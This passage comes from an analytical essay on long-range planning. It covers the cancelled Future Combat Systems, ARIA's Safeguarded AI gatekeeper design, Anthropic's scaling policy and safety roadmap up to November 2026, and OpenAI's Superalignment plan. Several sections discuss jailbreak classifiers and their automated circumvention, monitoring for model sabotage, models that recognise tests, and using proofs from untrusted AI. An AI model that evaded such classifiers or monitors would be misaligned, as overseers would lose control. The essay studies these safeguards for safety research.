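The Army planned to equip 15 brigades. In 2003 it estimated the cost of developing and buying FCS at $77.8 billion. Two years later, after it had restored systems it had earlier postponed and slowed down purchases, the estimate was $120.2 billion. In 2007 it dropped about a quarter of the systems, but the estimate fell only to $113.2 billion. (All three figures are in 2003 dollars.)

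Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles, and the Pentagon formally cancelled FCS that June. Gates said that relying on information to make up for thin armour did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. He also objected to the contract's fee structure and to the plan's lack of a role for the mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion.

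By then the Army had spent about $14 billion, according to RAND. Plummer says the cancellation cost "tens of billions", which looks too high unless it includes related programmes. A few radios, sensors and small robots passed to a successor programme, but the Army soon cancelled most of those too.

### What failed

RAND concluded that the Army's intent was largely correct but "the execution faced far too many challenges". Its study describes several kinds of failure, and some would have caused FCS to fail even if everything else had gone well.

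Money was probably the least important factor. Congress cut the programme's funding repeatedly, and the Army blamed its 2007 cuts entirely on the budget. With more money the Army could have kept all 18 systems, but the vehicles would still have been too heavy for the aircraft.

Poor management did more damage. The rushed approval, the separately written radio requirements and the slow process for changing anything were all avoidable. The Army also hired Boeing and its partner SAIC to run the whole project and paid much of their performance fee early, so it had less to offer them when the work got harder. Better managers would have discovered the conflicts sooner, but they would still have had to choose between heavy armour and vehicles light enough for a C-130 to carry.

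By 2009, most of the programme's 44 critical technologies had prototypes that worked in realistic conditions, but Pentagon guidelines called for them to reach that stage by the time full development was approved, six years earlier. The vehicles' weight and the network were still unsolved problems, and the concept depended on solving both. RAND points out that the two most important capabilities, flying the vehicles in C-130s and knowing where the enemy was, also had the weakest technical basis. A network that delivered 80% of what the Army asked for could have been fatal to a brigade without heavy armour, though it would have been useful to one that had it.

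The concept itself was therefore at fault, so RAND's verdict seems a little generous. No radio could have let crews know what a man standing beside a road intended. The Army had also never compared its concept with a serious alternative.

In the same 1999 plan, Shinseki ordered an interim force to bridge the gap until FCS was ready. For this the Army bought the Stryker, a wheeled vehicle based on an existing Canadian design. It signed the contract in November 2000, and the first Stryker brigade left for Iraq three years later. Stryker brigades also could not meet the target of deploying anywhere in the world within 96 hours, but they were still useful. Their success suggests that the wish for a lighter, faster Army was sound, and that the main mistakes were Shinseki's deadline and the trade of armour for information.

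### The 2025 changes to requirements

In August 2025 the Pentagon began to dismantle the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process through which the services had justified new equipment for about two decades. The Pentagon told the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, to stop approving individual services' requirements except where the law required it. Instead, the council is supposed to rank the joint force's most important operational problems. A new board will direct money towards those problems, and a new office will involve companies early in experimenting with solutions.

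Starting from problems is closer to how the Navy worked on War Plan Orange, where officers kept the same problem for two decades and replaced their solutions as they learned. It should also let the Pentagon try several solutions before writing hundreds of requirements for one. But an official can write a problem so that it allows only one answer. For example, the question "How can a brigade reach any country in 96 hours?" already assumes most of the FCS design.

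The change also gives each service more control over its own requirements, and the worst requirements for FCS came from inside the Army. The old council was a poor safeguard, since it approved them in April 2003 despite several warnings from transport engineers about the weight. Little is lost by removing it, but somebody outside the service still needs the power to reject requirements. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recommends independent reviews and phased investment, so that a programme has to show results before it receives more money. If a 2003 review had made further funding for FCS depend on a vehicle under 19 tons, it would have stopped the design or forced the Army to drop the C-130 requirement.

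### Organising around AI

Plummer, a former Army officer who now works for an AI policy advocacy group, uses the Pentomic Army and FCS to argue that the US military should not reorganise itself around AI until its leaders are confident both that AI will transform warfare and that it will work reliably in combat. In December 2025, Plummer thought they could not be confident of either. Language models made things up, and simple camouflage could fool image recognition. In one test, Marines hid in a cardboard box and walked up to an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them.

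Plummer wants the Pentagon to use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics and office work, and to replace the old computer systems that cannot run advanced models safely. Plummer also argues that an independent red team should try to break any AI system before it helps select or attack targets. Combat units should experiment with AI in the field, and the Pentagon should delay plans to reorganise until the people using AI trust it.

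The evidence about particular models will soon be out of date. Plummer's point about deception should last longer, because businesses that use AI successfully seldom face an enemy working full-time to mislead their systems. The historical argument is weaker than it looks, since Plummer picks mostly failures and plays down even AirLand Battle. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* offers a useful counterexample in GPS. In 1977 congressional auditors criticised the project because its future users had not formally established that they needed it, and the portable receivers of the 1991 Gulf War still weighed eight kilograms. American forces now worry that they depend on GPS too much. However, the Army could find out whether GPS worked without first redesigning its divisions.

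Plummer also praises the Pentagon's "slow and steady" approach, but admits that it may be mostly bureaucratic inertia. The French army was slow and steady in the 1930s, when Gamelin restricted exercises with tanks and asked for more study. The US Navy also waited to build most of its carriers, but it used the time to fly aircraft from *Langley* and run war games, some of which it lost. The value of Plummer's advice to wait therefore depends on the field experiments done in the meantime.

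## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024–2026

The Safeguarded AI programme had a plan as explicit as the one behind Future Combat Systems. In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million grant after two conversations.

Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government's counterpart to DARPA. ARIA committed £59 million to it over four years (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", designed and directed the programme. He wanted AI to have the kind of safety assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

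### Why the plan needed a consensus

Developers usually test an AI model by asking it a fixed set of questions, or by having skilled people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These methods can reveal problems but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try everything. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a stronger standard, a proof that the probability of harm does not exceed a given limit under any condition the system might plausibly meet.

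Dalrymple's theory of victory was that if researchers showed that AI with such guarantees was feasible and useful, a global scientific consensus might form around it. Governments and companies could then agree to use their most powerful AI only inside guaranteed systems. Those systems would eventually defend humanity against rogue AI well enough to make it safe to lift the restriction. Dalrymple thought governments and companies might accept the restriction if it lasted less than 15 years and if restricted AI yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

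Dalrymple backed this up with a simple game between two players, each of whom either restricts their AI or races. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with unrestricted AI that turns out well, and 0 means a catastrophic accident. He assumed that unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident and restricted AI has a 0.6% chance. The restriction lasts ten years, during which restricted AI yields about 17% of the value of unrestricted AI.

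| One player's expected payoff | The other restricts | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| If it restricts | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| If it races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is restricting or racing. Mutual restriction and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and on these numbers a player should restrict only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do the same. Even with a working product, each side would still have had to believe that the other would use it.

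The plan also implicitly required the players to agree that ordinary AI carries a high risk of an accident. With the other assumptions unchanged, if both put the chance of an accident below about 34%, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Dalrymple set this chance at 50% because it was the least confident guess available, not because evidence pointed to it. No demonstration on a power grid would have brought the players to agree on how dangerous ordinary AI is.

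### How the gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple called the safeguard a "gatekeeper". For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Grid engineers, helped by AI assistants of about human ability, write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves. People review every change to it.
2. Groups with a stake in the grid agree on a safety specification in the same mathematical language. It might require that the chance of the AI harming somebody who would have been fine if it had done nothing is below 1 in 10,000.
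3. A much more powerful AI, which the operators keep isolated, trains a controller for the grid. It also searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in every situation the model allows.
4. A small program checks the proof. Researchers have already verified this checker, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote the proof.
5. If the proof passes, the operators can put the controller to work. A monitor compares the real grid with the model, and a simpler backup controller takes over if something looks wrong.

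In one version, the check runs before every action, and the controller may act only if the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards.

The fourth step is clever because it lets people use the work of an AI they have good reason to distrust. The approach is weak at the first step, since a proof covers only the model of the grid, not the grid itself. If engineers leave out of the model the possibility that one storm can cut two power lines at once, a controller could pass the check and still black out a city. Dalrymple knew this, so he looked for early applications that scientists already understood well and that were difficult mainly because they had many interacting parts.

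He organised the programme around three objections that he expected from sceptics:

- Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. A tools track would answer this by building a language and software for writing models, specifications and proofs.
- Even with a specification, AI that provably meets it would not be economically competitive. A machine-learning track would train a controller that beat the uncertified alternatives.
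- Even if such AI existed, nobody would use it. An applications track would get an organisation to run it for real. The grid was an attractive candidate, since balancing Britain's cost £7 billion in 2022/23.

This is unusually good concept-led planning because it traces each piece of work to a claim that the work could disprove. Neither the planners of AWPD-1 nor the designers of Future Combat Systems did this for their most important assumptions.

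### Stopping the machine-learning track

In April 2025 ARIA published *Safeguarded AI* (2025), its call for the second track. The agency planned to give up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and then to award £18 million to a single British non-profit. The winner would have to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere. It would also need excellent security, because AI that reliably meets any specification would also meet one written by a criminal. Applications were to close on 1 October.

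The call asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and to predict how much those tools would improve without the grant. The track ended because they were improving faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Results from tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to soon acquire many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to pay for.

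Dalrymple mentioned to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose nobody. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could do that so close to the deadline. He agreed, and the three of them called the chief executive, who told them to go ahead. The money went to the tools track.

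ARIA gives its programme directors the authority to choose which projects to fund, as long as they can justify their choices internally. That authority partly explains the speed, but so does the structure of the award. ARIA had split it into a cheap first phase and an expensive second one, and had warned applicants that it might fund no one. When the premise failed, ARIA had not signed the large contract, and no organisation had hired staff who depended on it. By the time the problems with Future Combat Systems were obvious, the programme had the support of contractors and Army branches, and a chief of staff had publicly committed to it.

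The episode was also less orderly than it looks from outside. The man who could stop the selection didn't think of doing so until a colleague suggested it. Teams that had spent months on proposals lost the chance to compete. According to ARIA, nobody argued for continuing, which is partly why the decision was quick.

### From consensus to resilience

A few months later, ARIA dropped the applications track's planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The agency said AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original demonstrations were meant to show a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. If developers already sell dangerous abilities through chat services, a grid controller with safety guarantees may still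 be useful, but it no longer keeps those abilities away from anyone.

Dalrymple then became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the programme's thesis from May 2026, she gave a second reason for changing course besides the pace of AI: timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely. She doesn't say why, but the pace of AI was probably part of the reason, since the programme's demonstrations were due only at the end of 2027. If very capable AI arrives before then, governments and companies will have to decide whether to hold back without having seen the alternative demonstrated.

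The new aim is societal resilience. AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, and Ammann wants AI to also prove that the software is correct. Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and feedback is quick. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. DARPA's HACMS programme had set a precedent by putting verified software into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood a red team's attack. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

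A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes the current funding call. Teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, and a central red team attacks each finished system. The teams can therefore find out within months if their work has failed.

### A correction or a retreat

| Premise of the 2024 plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ARIA must pay a team to adapt AI for writing models and proofs | Failed, because general-purpose models improved so quickly |
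| Developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available | Failed, according to ARIA |
| An international consensus on gatekeepers can form in time | Less likely, according to Ammann |
| People can safely use proofs written by AI they don't trust | Survived, with strong new evidence for software |
| Experts can write adequate models and specifications of physical systems | Open; the tools track continues, and early projects have produced some models |
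| Guaranteed AI can compete with ordinary AI in industry | Open; ARIA cancelled the main demonstrations |

ARIA says its "conviction in the vision" has not changed. The change was arguably a successful correction. Dalrymple saw from the evidence that his forecast was wrong and moved the money before anyone had spent it. The proof checker, the modelling language and much of the staff carried over. The 2024 thesis had already listed resilience among the benefits.

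But the 2024 thesis also explained how the danger from AI would fall to an acceptable level and who would have to agree to what, whereas Ammann's thesis explains how to make software and infrastructure safer. Secure software would give criminals and rogue AI fewer ways to attack, much as the defensive acceleration endgame recommends. It wouldn't stop somebody from designing a pathogen or talking an employee into revealing a password, and Ammann doesn't claim it would be enough. By Convergence Analysis's standard, the programme now has a strategy but no endgame.

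After its 1933 war game, the US Navy kept its goal and changed the route. ARIA did nearly the reverse, keeping most of its tools but changing their purpose. The decision about the £18 million was a good correction. But the programme has dropped its original theory of victory, so it is wrong to call that theory "unchanged". Dropping it was probably still right, because a funder with £59 million had little hope of bringing rival states to an agreement, and pretending otherwise would have wasted the money.

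Unfortunately, nobody tested the most interesting claims. ARIA did not find out whether an AI system can provably meet a safety specification for a real grid at a competitive cost. Circumstances changed before any experiment could refute the gatekeeper approach, so another group could reasonably try it again.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The revised plan is a bet that general-purpose AI can do the hard work of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as specified. Within two weeks of ARIA's announcement, Kleppmann (2025), an outside researcher, made the same bet in *Prediction*. He argued that proofs suit language models well because it doesn't matter if a model makes something up, since the checker rejects the bad proof and the model has to try again.

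A large test came less than a year later, when Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Such work had previously taken experts years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software unusual inputs to see if it crashes. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

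Claude turned the existing crash tests into formal specifications. A test tries many inputs, while a proof covers every input up to a set size, here 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, and to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says a typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

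RISC-V chips are much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, but the method is already spreading. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program. The team used AI models guided by human experts.

These results strongly support the decision to cancel the machine-learning track. A general-purpose model wrote proofs on a huge scale without the specialised non-profit that ARIA had planned to create. Theorem's expertise presumably helped, so "by default" probably doesn't mean without specialists.

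They provide much less evidence about the original gatekeeper. Claude's specification took almost no work to write, because everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and a processor's behaviour is written down in a manual. No such manual exists for a power grid. Not crashing is also a modest standard, since a library that gives wrong answers could still pass unless its test happened to check them. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows the published standard.

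Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the right specification and model. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point is consistent with Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, who thinks AI has made the method mainstream but still doesn't feel confident when told a system is "formally verified". This matters for safety because a checker can catch a false proof, but not a gap that a misaligned model has helped write into the specification. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, and plans tools to help people find hidden assumptions before they approve something.

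The library proofs also raise the question of whether ARIA should fund new proof tools, since it is supposed to fund only what is unlikely to happen without it. Claude produced its 180 million lines with Rocq, an existing proof system, although Ammann argues that such software was built for people and won't suit large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. Better tools might make such work faster and easier to audit, and AI companies have less obvious reasons to build models of grids or epidemics. If they start doing that too, the reason for ending the machine-learning track will also apply to the tools.

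## Anthropic's capability thresholds and safety roadmap, 2023–2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, starts from dangerous abilities that AI models might acquire, whereas ARIA started from a picture of a safer world. The RSP is the most developed capability-responsive plan in AI safety. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They say these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

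Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them in 2026. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

### If-then rules

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have certain protections in place or pause. A capability threshold is the level of ability that requires stronger protections. Anthropic called the sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

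The rule for chemical and biological weapons worked as follows.

1. The threshold is a model that could significantly help somebody with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Staff test for this ability each time "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, grows fourfold. Under the first version, the tests had to leave a sixfold margin below the threshold. Six is more than four, so a model that passed one round of tests should have stayed below the threshold until the next.
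3. From October 2024, Anthropic also had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. Doubt alone could therefore trigger the safeguards.
4. If staff cannot make that case, ASL-3 protections must be in place. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Slower monitors look for anything the classifiers missed. Security staff restrict access to the model's weights and limit how fast data can leave the network, so that a thief cannot quickly copy such large files.

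The second step was weaker than it looks. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. The last step came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 after deciding it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

### What the rules achieved

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies, and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. When Anthropic released it, he published a long personal account of what had and hadn't worked. In it he defends his own revision, but also blames himself for parts of the old design.

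The clearest success he cites is resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured the company to have them.

Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked, decided which customers should be exempt, and made sure partners selling access to Claude followed the same rules. These employees had different managers and priorities and didn't all agree about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, they worked together because the goal was public and had the leadership's support.

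However, the coordination had a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not cover Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The gap was still open when Karnofsky published his account.

Karnofsky thinks the results for security were mixed. The effort to stop people stealing model weights may have drawn attention from dull improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some believed it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Future Combat Systems had a similar problem with its weight limit, which some managers called a stretch goal and others treated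 as binding.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, and it activated ASL-3 later that month. It argued that the main danger was many users getting around the safeguards, not theft by a few employees. That argument is reasonable, but narrowing the standard just before having to meet it gives outsiders less reason to trust Anthropic's next one.

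### Where the rules broke down

The first problem was that the evidence stayed ambiguous. Karnofsky had imagined a threshold that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough to persuade governments to act. Anthropic found no such threshold. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. If it had paused, it would have been asking others to respond to a danger it could not demonstrate.

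The next level of protection also looked out of reach. Staff generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might well need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do it that fast without pausing development or nearly pausing it, possibly for years. He writes that the goals felt "daunting and abstract". Staff could pursue long shots, or improve security a little at a time and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

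Finally, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have hurt Anthropic badly, because the company would then have had to slow down or pause alone. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure. Closed military concepts create a similar pressure once a government has approved money for them.

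The public record is consistent with his account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for a revision for a year, so this model did not prompt it, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But in 2024 the company had also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Outsiders could fairly suspect that Anthropic tends to change thresholds when models get close to them.

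### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that this commitment always had exceptions. The first version had one for an extreme emergency, and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

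Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps this structure.

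| If AI systems can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong case that users and thieves will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case even for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-level theft |
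| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong case that the models will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up important research | Complete certain security, monitoring and testing projects | Make a strong case covering top-tier states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building AI that can greatly accelerate AI research, or if all its competitors with such AI can make strong safety cases that Anthropic cannot yet match. Both conditions require strong evidence about rivals' work, which Anthropic admits it will often lack, so neither promise is likely to apply often. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

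The new policy also requires two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and that the same Risk Report disclosed the gap in the classifiers.

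The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

### GovAI's view

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy. They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have signaled to the world that the danger was serious, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk and then defends going ahead would attract much less attention. Other companies might weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. If the problem really is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

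They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic kept its promise and paused, it would fall behind. If it kept the promise but used the exception, it would have an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. They prefer a company that drops a promise openly to one that formally keeps it but doesn't follow it. They also value the information about internal models and note that the existing protections remain.

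This is a good argument against keeping the old promise, but Anthropic could have kept the lower research threshold and attached a milder consequence to it, such as an outside review. According to the policy, it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements, but version 3.4 still has none for automated research. Williams and Freund also suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, which would cost little.

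They and others object that Anthropic evaluates its own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company promises to make good arguments and then decides for itself which arguments are good. Anthropic later partly addressed this objection when, in April, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

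### Eight months of the Roadmap

Anthropic last updated the Roadmap on 19 October 2026, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of goals it has finished or changed.

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Study how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met, but Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
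| Plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Delayed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, which describes how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
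| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants in a bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |

The last result is the most convincing because Anthropic chose in advance a test that it could have failed. An automated system tried to get past three generations of biological weapons classifiers on eight questions. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. However, the test covered only one kind of safeguard.

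The secure research environment shows the value of prototyping. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but after building prototypes, it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. However, it had done little on the physical security included in the original goal.

The retired goal is more worrying. Anthropic kept the Constitution up to date and assessed its models against it, but did not test its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models as extensively as it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of training data, which was sensible because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. Alignment is one of the Roadmap's four main areas, yet it now has no dated goal of its own while Anthropic considers a replacement.

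The timing is also tight. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, while the target date for its broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027.

### The November declaration

Under version 3.4, models cross the automated research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if they could plausibly be responsible for doubling the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the progress.

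In August, Anthropic still thought it was below the threshold but was less sure than before. A news report carried by Webull says Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered improvements. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

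Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from an amendment to the company's share prospectus. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A warning threshold should work this way, because a developer that waits for proof has less time to prepare.

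In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expected AI companies to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a seemingly harmless model crossed it. The November declaration is some evidence against this, and it supports Karnofsky's claim that a company will be more honest about danger when honesty has milder consequences for it. Under the old policy, the same announcement would have required Anthropic to pause or invoke the exception. But companies also have legal reasons to be frank about risks in a prospectus, so the policy change may not fully explain the declaration.

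Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A flexible policy evidently does not rule out restraint. But the threshold concerns models that speed up research inside the company, and a pause in general release does little about those.

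Outsiders also have trouble checking any of this. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its conclusions about the risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers cannot see much of the basis for those conclusions.

### Goals without an endgame

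The Roadmap is a list of near-term goals rather than a theory of victory, and Karnofsky designed it that way. He argues that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, as a runner gains more from chasing a personal record than a world record. For each goal, he and his colleagues asked who would need to be involved and whether those people thought it was possible. He rejects the old method of deriving goals from what would make the risk low. By contrast, *The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the head of a safety research group at Anthropic, starts from what a developer must accomplish for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well.

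Parts of a theory of victory appear elsewhere in Anthropic's documents. The industry-wide recommendations describe how to keep catastrophic risk low "through a period of rapid advances", and Anthropic uses them to guide its planning. Some of the Roadmap's goals follow from them. For example, the plan to record and analyse all important AI development inside the company addresses the danger of sabotage by employees or models. But the recommendations don't describe a stable state after that period, which Convergence Analysis calls an endgame.

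They also depend on other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the missing causal step as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Eleven companies have similar frameworks, which is good evidence that rivals copy Anthropic, but Williams and Freund worry that they will copy weaker promises too.

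Amodei no longer relies on example alone. The essay proposes laws that would limit the speed of AI development and prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A related goal in the Roadmap is to publish proposals on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, or explain why Anthropic has not done so. Such proposals would bring Anthropic closer to a strategy for the whole industry.

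Anthropic's strategy still assumes that somebody can build very powerful AI safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but neither the current policy nor the Roadmap specifies what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

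## Plans to have AI do safety research

Anthropic's roadmap lists projects for people to finish before AI systems can automate research. More ambitious plans rely on that automation. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), developers could first build AI that is about as good as a human researcher and trustworthy enough to do the remaining work. OpenAI set up a team around this concept in 2023. AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, based a longer plan on it in 2026.

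### OpenAI's four-year deadline

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027.

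At the time, developers relied on people to judge a model's answers during training, which stops working once the model is much more capable than its judges. The team wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", give it vast computing power, and have it help align more capable successors. This plan led to three lines of work.

1. To train the automated researcher, the team would use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. It would also study how models carry over what they learn from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
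2. To find out whether the training had worked, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. To test the whole process, it would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them.

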